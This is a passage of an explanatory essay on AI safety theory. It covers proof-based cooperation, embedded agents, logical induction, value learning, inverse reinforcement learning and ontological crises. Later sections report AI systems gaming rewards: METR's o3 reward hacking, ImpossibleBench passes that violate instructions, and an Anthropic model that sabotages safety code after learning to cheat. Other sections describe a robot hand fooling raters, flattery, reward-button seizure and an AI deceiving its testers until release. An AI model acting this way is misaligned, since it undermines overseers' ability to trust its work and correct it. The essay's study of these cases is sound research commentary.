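Barasz and colleagues use proof instead. (Russell and colleagues cite the workshop version, which has Patrick LaVictoire as first author.) Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, though it might seem that they could just as well both defect, each waiting for the other. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and Prov(A) again mean that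 there is a proof of A.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it can prove that FairBot 1 does, so Prov(A) → B.
2. For the same reason, Prov(B) → A.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half, so Prov(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates.

Löb's theorem prevented the robot in the previous section from approving its own copy, but here it leads the FairBots to cooperate. The robot needed Prov(A) → A for every statement A, while the FairBots need it for only one, and their own code makes that implication true.

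The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

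The table shows how many points each program gets against various opponents.

| Program | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

These programs have unlimited time to look for proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that a version with a large enough limit on proof length would also cooperate with itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops the theory for such limited programs. It cites the 2015 article, and FLI's grant programme funded the work. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation in an appendix.

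The method depends on exact proofs about what another program will do, and nobody can produce these for a large neural network. Cooperation between AI systems is also not always good for people. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners cooperate against the police. A company that uses one AI to check another's work would not want the two to cooperate.

### An agent inside the world it models

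The best-known theoretical model of a general agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit in its program, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player.

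A delivery robot, by contrast, is part of the world it acts in. Its computer can overheat or get wet, its map has to fit in a memory much smaller than the city, and its own movements are among the things it has to predict. AIXI can't represent a world that contains something like itself, because it considers only computable environments and no computer could run AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AIXI agent therefore doesn't consider any environment that contains a second AIXI agent.

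An agent that knows its own code can also go wrong when it asks what would happen if it acted differently. In Demski and Garrabrant's "five-and-ten problem", such an agent wants as much money as possible and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, it takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

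1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So Prov(P) → P, and the agent's formal system can prove this from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.

The agent makes no logical mistake, and more reasoning would not change its decision. An agent that uses probabilities has a similar difficulty. The probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is the probability of both divided by the probability that it takes the $10. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

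An ordinary planning program avoids the problem because it doesn't predict its own choice. It puts each action into its model from outside, as a video game player would, and compares the results. This works well unless something important in the world depends on the program's own code, for example because there are copies of the program or because somebody can predict what it will do.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world, which is to have it predict its own actions and observations together as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter used a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then observes the number it chose. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match its action. These are worst-case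 sequences, and they do not know whether the agent would ever choose one. They also proved that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any environment that involves no chance.

MIRI researchers had found a more thorough solution in 2015. They gave the agent, and the environments it considers, access to a "reflective oracle", a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. The agent can then model other agents of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer could approximate it, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. They are less convinced by a 2012 paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, which Russell and colleagues cite alongside Soares's report on realistic world-models. In the paper's most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits in the memory of a machine that computes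 the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

An agent with limited time also can't know everything that follows from its beliefs. It may know how to calculate π without knowing whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about an unseen coin toss because the agent can resolve it by thinking alone.

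Standard probability theory doesn't allow an agent to assign a 10% probability to the digit being a 7, even though that is sensible when there are ten digits and no reason to favour one. The theory requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so if the digit is in fact a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. The agent must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives a probability of zero. The theory therefore describes only agents that have already worked out every logical consequence of what they know.

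Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day, the prices change, traders buy and sell, and a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The agent is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit its prices. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

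If the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys one share a day risks a limited amount until the proof appears and then makes 50 cents a day. The criterion rules out unlimited profit at limited risk, so the price has to rise. If the agent prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for every n, a trader can sell one share a day and pay out $1 about one day in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a day. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, provided there is no efficient way to predict the digits.

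Traders can even profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose deduction shows that at least one of two statements is true, but neither has a proof. A trader who bought ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, paid $5 for shares now worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. Because traders can profit this way, the paper distinguishes logical induction from a simple market in what someone will prove.

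Many useful properties follow from this criterion. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. A logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the next output being 0, 1 or 2, long before it could run the program to check. It also learns to trust the formal system behind its theorems, even though that system can't prove its own consistency, and to trust its own future beliefs more than its present ones. The self-modifying robot could not get this kind of trust from proof alone.

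Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by giving a program for one. On day n, the program combines the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders, limiting what each can lose and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches through all possible sets of prices until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. These gains always total less than $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

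This search would take far too long for practical use. There is also no general way to calculate how long a user would have to wait for a good answer. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day by which its price will be close to $1 and stay there, because such a program could also be used to decide which statements have proofs. They call their method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and point out that it includes no way to choose what to reason about.

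### What the theory offers real systems

These results only weakly support the claim that solving the four problems would make capable systems more reliable and predictable. FairBot is predictable, but only to someone who can prove theorems about its opponent. A logical inductor will eventually have reasonable beliefs, but nobody can calculate when. So far, neither has given engineers a method for making a large neural network more reliable.

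*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* makes a stronger claim in the corresponding passage. It says that designing a powerful AI without thoroughly understanding these problems might increase the risk of unintended consequences, for two reasons. Developers would lack tools that could have made the system more reliable, which only restates the article's claim in reverse. They would also risk "the collapse of shaky foundations", meaning that gaps in the theory could themselves cause a system to fail.

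Critics can reply that none of these gaps has caused a known failure in a deployed system. Löb's theorem had nothing to do with a coding agent cheating on its checks or language models ignoring a shutdown warning. Language models also give rough answers to mathematical questions they haven't worked out, although their developers built them without a theory of logical uncertainty.

Demski and Garrabrant separate the engineering problem of building an agent from the problem of understanding "what it even means to build a learning agent like that", and they work on the second. Their model of success is AIXI. Nobody can run it, but they feel they understand how an agent outside its environment works, and they want to understand agents inside their environments equally well. The five-and-ten problem matters to MIRI's researchers because it shows that a natural definition of "what would happen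 if I did this" is wrong, and they don't claim that a real robot will take the $5 bill.

By that standard, the research has made progress. Logical induction gives a precise account of good reasoning about unproved mathematics, and reflective oracles show how an ideal agent could model others like itself. But the standard makes the research hard for outsiders to evaluate, because a clearer understanding may not lead to fewer failures. MIRI later changed its strategy.

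Engineers have often built working machines before they understood the theory behind them. Steam engines had pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on any heat engine's efficiency in 1824. Their builders could learn from each engine that failed. If AI developers can do the same, they may not need the theory in advance. The strongest reason to work on it early is that some failures would be hard to detect or undo.

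Correlated decisions are probably the most relevant of the four problems to current systems. Companies run many copies of the same language model at once, and if one copy makes a mistake or chooses a bad strategy, the others are likely to do the same. A developer who treats a thousand copies as a thousand independent checks will therefore be too confident in the result.

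## Value learning, or acquiring human preferences instead of writing them down

Better reasoning does not help if an agent has the wrong goal. Russell and colleagues therefore also ask, still under validity, how a very capable agent could come to share people's preferences. Their argument has three steps:

1. An agent that acts powerfully in many domains needs preferences that cover all of them, and it may not be practical for people to write these down.
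2. Rewarding the agent for good behaviour is no substitute, because a sophisticated agent is likely to manipulate its rewards or take control of them.
3. Researchers should therefore look for ways to build systems that "learn or acquire values at run time".

The third step only supports doing research. Even if the first two steps are true, every method of learning values could still fail.

### A utility function for the law

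Russell and colleagues' example for the first step is a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Laws mostly forbid or require particular actions, while a utility function would also have to score the many outcomes that the law doesn't address. Even a literal version is far beyond anyone's abilities, and it would work badly. If a law bans vehicles from the pavement and a delivery robot mounts the pavement to let an ambulance past, a judge would excuse this, but a literal utility function would deduct points.

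According to the article, people manage with such laws because legislators expect others to apply them flexibly, case by case, and those people presumably already have background values that an artificial agent may lack. Russell and colleagues added the remark about background values after the January draft, which mentions only flexible interpretation.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues that the same difficulty affects much simpler goals. A very capable machine with the goal of curing cancer without harming the patient might still steal resources, kidnap people for experiments or cover the countryside with robotic laboratories. Soares quotes Russell for the general reason, which is that a system whose goal depends on only some of the things it can change will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about those others. MIRI released the report on 29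 January 2015, six days after the date on the January draft that cites it.

Designers who add the missing items to the goal must also weight them correctly. Suppose a delivery robot can divide 10 units of effort between speed and care. If speed earns 3 points per unit and care earns 2, the robot scores highest by putting all its effort into speed. The same is true if care earns 2.9 points, but at 3.1 the robot puts all its effort into care and never arrives. A goal with diminishing returns would lead the robot to divide its effort between the two, but the designers would then have to know how quickly the value of each additional unit falls.

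Soares also describes how, in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines. The designers had not thought of this, so they had not ruled it out. Taylor et al. (2016) report that naive attempts to specify a goal such as finding a cure "without doing anything drastic" usually reward unintended behaviour too.

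The first step still holds for formal utility functions, since nobody has written one for the law. But language models have weakened the point about background values. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and a current model can easily explain why the robot should make way for the ambulance. Developers can therefore give a model rules in ordinary language and rely on it to interpret them, although it may not act on its interpretation.

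### Goodhart's law and control of the reward

Designers could instead reward an agent whenever it does well and leave it to work out how. Russell and colleagues expect this to produce "an effect similar to Goodhart's Law". The usual summary of the law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a depot pays its couriers for every attempted delivery, some will ring the bell and leave before anyone can answer.

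The article refers to a more extreme version, in which the agent takes over the measuring device itself. Suppose an operator presses a button that gives a robot 1 point after each good delivery, and the robot earns 40 points a day. If it got hold of the button, it could earn 40 points a minute. Soares therefore expects a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind to behave as intended only until it gains decisive control over its rewards. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* uses the word "wirehead" for an agent that hijacks its own reward function.

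This argument assumes that the agent's goal is to get reward, but as Turner and Tadepalli noted, training doesn't necessarily produce that goal. A robot that has earned points for deliveries might end up valuing deliveries, or something that coincided with them in training. A weaker version of the argument doesn't need the assumption. If a robot happens to tamper with the button during training, the extra points will strengthen that behaviour, whatever the robot's goal is.

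Bill Hibbard proposed a different remedy, defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. Suppose a vacuum cleaner gets points when its camera shows a clean floor. It could get all the points by sticking a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. A cleaner with a model-based utility function first infers the state of the room from everything it has seen and done, including putting up the photograph. In its model the floor is still dirty, so it gets no points for the photograph.

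The remedy works only if the model is accurate and the designers can find "dirt" in it. Finding it may be hard if the agent built the model itself. The remedy also leaves open what the utility function should reward. Hibbard places his work alongside three papers from a 2011 conference that applied the mathematics of rational agents to related questions. One of them, by Daniel Dewey, proposed that the agent should learn the utility function as well.

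### Learning what to value

Dewey argues in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. His alternative agent is uncertain which utility function is the right one. It has a probability for each candidate and a rule for changing these probabilities as it gains experience. It scores an action a as follows:

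value of a = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the agent might do and observe, and U is a candidate utility function. The agent scores every history that could follow the action using every candidate, weighting each score by how probable that candidate would be after that history.

Suppose a customer wants a parcel left either on the doorstep or with a neighbour, and the robot assigns a 60% probability to the doorstep. The robot scores 10 points for leaving the parcel in the right place and 0 for leaving it in the wrong one. It loses 1 point if it asks the customer.

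- Leave it on the doorstep without asking: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Ask, then follow the answer: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot asks because it takes into account the value of what it will know later. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the same rule with a drone that could deliver a sandwich to someone's home or workplace.

The rule for learning from experience must account for how the robot's questions affect the answers. Suppose going to the neighbour reduces the value of the outcome by 4, so asking a neutral question is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 − 1 = 7.4. The robot could also ask a leading question, to which every customer answers "doorstep". If it takes that answer at face value, the leading question is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it has a reason to mislead the customer. If it allows for the fact that every customer gives this answer, it learns nothing from the answer. The doorstep remains 60% likely,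 and the leading question is worth only 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identifies when value-learning agents face this problem and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Soares points out that designers cannot simply forbid a system from influencing its operator, because any question it asks will influence the operator in some way. *New year, new research agenda post* describes an extreme case in which an AI assumes that people cannot be manipulated, and so takes their approval of a deception as proof that they love being deceived.

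A system that asks questions also needs to know which ones matter. Soares imagines a system whose training examples show happy people as good and suffering people as bad. It might conclude that anything human-shaped that looks happy is valuable, and plan to build cheap mechanical dolls that smile. The programmers would want it to check whether the smiling things need brains. But it might spend its first week asking about wind and its second on altitude, and ask about brains only after the programmers had lost interest.

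Learning about people's values is different from adopting them. Soares compares this with contraception. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are wrong. A machine could understand exactly what its designers wanted without being motivated to do it. Tests may not reveal the difference, because a system that knows its operators disapprove of its goals has a reason to pass every test until they release it. Value learning therefore has to connect what the system learns about people to what it tries to achieve. Dewey's formula makes this connection by definition, but only for an agent that follows it.

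### Inverse reinforcement learning

The article's main suggestion for gathering evidence of human preferences is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and Andrew Ng and Russell presented the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

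Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. The inverse problem starts from the policy. The observer knows the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and the discount factor γ. It also sees a policy π, which it assumes is optimal, and looks for a reward function R that would make it so. This requires, for every state s and every action a,

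Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward someone can expect by taking action a in state s and following π from then on. In words, no single departure from the policy would have been an improvement.

Many reward functions pass this test, including useless ones. If every state has the same reward c, both sides equal c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal. The observed behavior is therefore consistent with the person having no preferences at all.

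Less trivial candidate rewards are also hard to tell apart. Suppose a robot watches a woman who always chooses tea when her kitchen has both tea and coffee. All the rewards in this table explain her choice, but they imply different choices if the tea ran out and fetching more carried a penalty of 3 units.

| Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Would she fetch more tea? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Yes |
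| 5 | 4 | No |
| 0 | 0 | No |

Ng and Russell preferred candidate rewards that were small and made the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. This rule excludes the constant reward. It is a convenient way to pick an answer, but a person's real preferences need not follow it.

The ambiguity does little harm if the system only has to copy the person. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's speed, time in the right-hand lane and number of collisions. If the learner matches the expert's average on every feature, it gets as much reward as the expert whatever the weights are, so it does not need to know them. The ambiguity matters when the system can do things the expert never could, which is the case Russell and colleagues are concerned about.

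Watching a person in different surroundings narrows down which preferences could explain their behaviour. Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that acts for someone in a series of tasks. Whenever it does worse than the person would have, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The aim is to keep surprises rare. This approach suits tasks in which a surprise does little damage.

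Another problem Soares raises is that existing methods define preferences over what people observe. Suppose a man asks a system to take his friend into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the money it saved on making the man's life more comfortable. If it reports in both cases that the friend is safe, the man will observe a better life in the second case, though he would be horrified if he knew the truth.

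### How rational is the person?

The description so far assumes that the observed person makes no mistakes. In the January draft, Russell and colleagues describe the actor as "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself", and *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* uses the same words. The printed article changes this to a "rational or nearly rational" actor. The new wording fits the earlier research better, because Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, and someone who is still learning makes mistakes and tries things out. The word "nearly" also allows for some human error.

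How much error to allow makes a large difference. A common way to model a nearly rational person is to say that better options are more likely, but not certain. If smoking a cigarette has utility u and not smoking has utility 0, the chance that the person smokes is

P(smoke) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βu))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose someone who says they want to quit smokes on nine occasions out of ten. Then βu must be about 2.2, but different values of β and u fit this same behaviour. If β is 1, smoking has a utility of 2.2. If β is 0.1, the person chooses much less reliably and the utility is 22. If β is −1, the person tends to choose the worse option and the utility is −2.2.

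Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this into a general objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. A planner that perfectly maximises a reward R acts exactly like one that perfectly minimises −R. The same behaviour also fits a person with no preferences and a planner that simply produces it.

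Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not help here. The perverse explanation is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs, and the explanation without preferences may be simpler than both. Observing more behaviour does not help either, since all three explanations predict the same behaviour.

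An observer therefore needs assumptions about people that do not come from watching them. One such assumption is that people are nearly rational, which rules out the perverse planner. People make similar assumptions about each other all the time, for instance that someone who cries out in pain wants the pain to stop. Learning values may therefore still be possible, but designers have to supply some judgement about which human actions are mistakes, and errors in that judgement will affect the values the system learns.

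### Making the person a partner

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, drops this assumption. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn it to do well. Because the reward is the human's, a robot that watches someone enjoy coffee learns to make coffee for that person rather than to want coffee for itself.

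The human now has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

| Person makes | Robot concludes and makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | Staples are better: 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 |
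| One of each | Both are about as good: 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

Someone acting alone would make two staples, because staples are worth slightly more. But when a robot is watching, it is better to make one of each, because the robot can then infer that the difference in value is small. A robot that assumed it was watching an ordinary expert would misinterpret that choice.

This uncertainty about the reward also makes the robot wait for a person's decision in the off-switch game. The method has been hard to use because the robot has to reason about everything the person might want and how the person would teach it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the fact that the human has full information to reduce the complexity of the calculation by an exponential factor. It also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.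 The robot still needs some model of how people choose, so Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies too.

### Specifying goals indirectly

People may not know what they want, in which case even a perfect record of their choices would not reveal it. Russell and colleagues mention methods for "specifying goals indirectly", which Bostrom reviewed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and suggest that these could become viable as systems become more capable. The designers would describe how to find the right goal and leave the system to find it. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the system would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be.

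Such a system could correct mistakes that its designers share. A machine built in 1800 to satisfy its engineers' existing values might have preserved their views on slavery, while one that worked out what they would think after considering more facts and arguments might not have.

Soares explains why this is dangerous as well as difficult. A system could look for moral arguments that would lead its operators to a settled view they approve of, but a powerful search for such arguments might find ones that cause a religious conversion or a psychotic breakdown. The designers could restrict the search to valid arguments, but they would need to define "valid". Asking the operators to judge an invalid but irresistible argument would not help, because reading it would change their judgement.

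*What is ambitious value learning?* treats ambitious value learning as an attempt only to define the behaviour people would want. The definition may assume unlimited computing power or the ability to ask a person any number of questions. An indirect method could therefore succeed as a definition without being something engineers could build.

### Human feedback and written principles

Developers of language models have adopted a simpler form of value learning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which cites both Russell and colleagues and Soares, divides the problem into two parts. Developers first train a model to predict people's feedback, then use its predictions as the reward for training an agent.

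The feedback usually consists of comparisons. A person sees two answers and picks the better one, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The formula for this prediction has the same form as the one for the smoker, with β set to 1. Training on human feedback therefore also treats people as nearly rational, and it counts a rater's consistent mistakes as preferences.

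The method meets part of the goal set out in the article, because the system acquires values from evidence and nobody has to write a utility function. However, most of the learning happens before release, not "at run time". The agent also trains against a single set of scores, so it lacks the uncertainty that made Dewey's agent and the cooperative robot ask questions.

Raters can judge only what they see. In experiments at OpenAI in 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI attributed this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

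In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in part of the training. This resembles the body-of-law example, except that the model interpreting the principles has learned a good deal about human values from text. The developers rely on the model's understanding of the principles to shape its motives, so Soares's distinction between knowing and caring applies directly.

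### Reward hacking in 2025

Researchers now use "reward hacking" for cases in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In June 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks. METR attributed the difference partly to o3 being able to see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one run, o3 had to make a program faster. Instead, it wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated.

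METR also asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, and it answered no all ten times. This is about as clear a case as one could expect of a system that can identify what people want and still not do it.

Cheating is hard to count when it may look like honest success. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini solved this in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. Any solution that passed therefore violated the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in a version based on real software projects, though some of these passes may reflect confusion about whether the tests or the instructions had priority.

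These results support a modest form of the article's second step. Capable systems exploit faulty scoring, and they do so more often when they can see how it works. But neither test offered the model any reward. The models had presumably learned in training to make tests pass, which is different from planning to take control of a reward signal.

An experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, published in November 2025, suggests that a model that learns to cheat in training can start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Telling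 the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated. The documents made cheating easier to discover than usual, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think that a system that learned people's preferences perfectly would still have the wrong goal, because people want things that harm them, get used to bad conditions and change their minds. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences do not capture everything people value. They propose that an AI with a given role, such as assistant, should meet standards for that role that the people it affects could agree on. Similarly, a good pharmacist follows professional standards rather than selling customers whatever they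 most want.

This proposal makes the task smaller, because an assistant does not need a theory of everything its user values. But the system still needs much of the same background knowledge of human values to interpret the standards in unforeseen cases. The proposal also gives less guidance for a system with no human counterpart, such as one with great influence over the future.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise the deeper doubt that some of people's existing values may be mistaken. An evolutionary debunking argument holds that people have some of their values because these helped their ancestors reproduce, which is no reason to think the values are correct. If such arguments succeed, people should change some of their values, and a system that faithfully learned the existing ones would learn the errors. Extrapolation might remove the errors, though it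 brings back the problem of persuasive but invalid arguments.

People also disagree with each other. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* asks whose values an AI should preserve and who should decide this. Soares adds that a small group would probably control the first very capable systems, so he wants them to serve everyone's interests. That raises the question of whether "everyone" includes children, animals and future people.

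Adding up preferences requires a common scale. Suppose three people score two plans:

| | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Plan 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Plan 1 has the higher total, although it gives Chloe nothing. If Chloe's feelings are twice as strong as her scores suggest, plan 2 has the higher total, 24 to 20. We cannot tell from her choices alone whether they are, because doubling all her scores would not change what she chooses.

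The survey mentions Bostrom's suggestion of a parliament, in which delegates represent the different views and vote. Its compilers worry that political manoeuvring could be undesirable. They also want to avoid plans that a few delegates love but most of the others hate or do not understand. Dale and Saad also favour a parliamentary approach and suggest ways to develop and test it. A parliament would still need a rule for how many seats each view gets.

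In practice, the companies that train language models make many of these decisions. They choose the raters and write both the raters' instructions and the principles. A user who disagrees with the result can switch to another company's model, but people affected by a model they don't use don't have that option.

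## Ontological crises, or goals stated in terms of a mistaken world model

An agent's goal, whether people write it down or the agent learns it, describes outcomes in terms of some model of the world. A capable agent will try to improve that model, and the improved version may not contain the things the goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), writing at MIRI, called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's "ontology" here is the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions.

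De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It knows only classical physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its programmers can write the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, whose basic description may not include atoms. It can now predict better, but it can't use its goal to score the outcomes it predicts, so it cannot plan until it has reinterpreted the goal. Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent observes, because the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent may manipulate it.

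*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* lists the problem under goal stability. Its example is an AI programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI first tries to increase people's compassion and church attendance. It then gains a complete scientific understanding of people and their consciousness, and discovers that souls do not exist. The survey suggests that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible could fail in the same way.

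The soul example is harder than the temperature example. Quantum physics still has something that corresponds to temperature, and a physicist could tell the agent what it is. Nothing in the AI's new science corresponds to a soul, so the programmers would have to decide what they would have asked for if they had known this. People who stop believing in souls usually still care about other people because they had other reasons to care, but the AI in the example has no other goal.

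### Tegmark's physics challenge

The soul example comes from Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), and the survey repeats it almost word for word. The 2015 article does not mention souls, but Russell and colleagues cite Tegmark's paper there when they ask how a system's learned versions of high-level human concepts would generalise "in radically new contexts". They add that if a system could learn some concepts reliably, people might use those concepts to define tasks and limits for it.

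Tegmark claims that a self-improving AI has reason both to keep its goals and to improve its model of the world. He argues that these aims can conflict, because a better model may show that the old goals are misguided or undefined. People often change their goals as they learn, and he sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence.

Tegmark also expects an AI to study itself, and like Soares he uses the example of contraception. Evolution gave people only rough substitutes for the goal of passing on their genes, such as a desire for sex. Tegmark thinks an AI might come to see its programmed goal as people see the goal of passing on their genes, and look for loopholes in it.

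Tegmark's last argument is about goals for the whole future. A fully defined goal would have to specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, which may not itself be well defined. Most possible arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so we can't judge from human experience how good they are. Tegmark lists some quantities that physics probably can define, such as the universe's total computing capacity or the share of its matter that is in human bodies. He finds none that is also desirable, and concludes that an AI with a rigorously defined goal could probably achieve it more fully by eliminating people.

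Tegmark's argument sets a stricter standard than a usable goal has to meet, because an agent only has to compare the outcomes it can bring about, and it can do that without scoring every arrangement of particles. Tegmark also says that only goals stated in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined, but de Blanc's agent had such a goal. Energy and particle arrangements are terms of present physics, which Tegmark notes is still incomplete.

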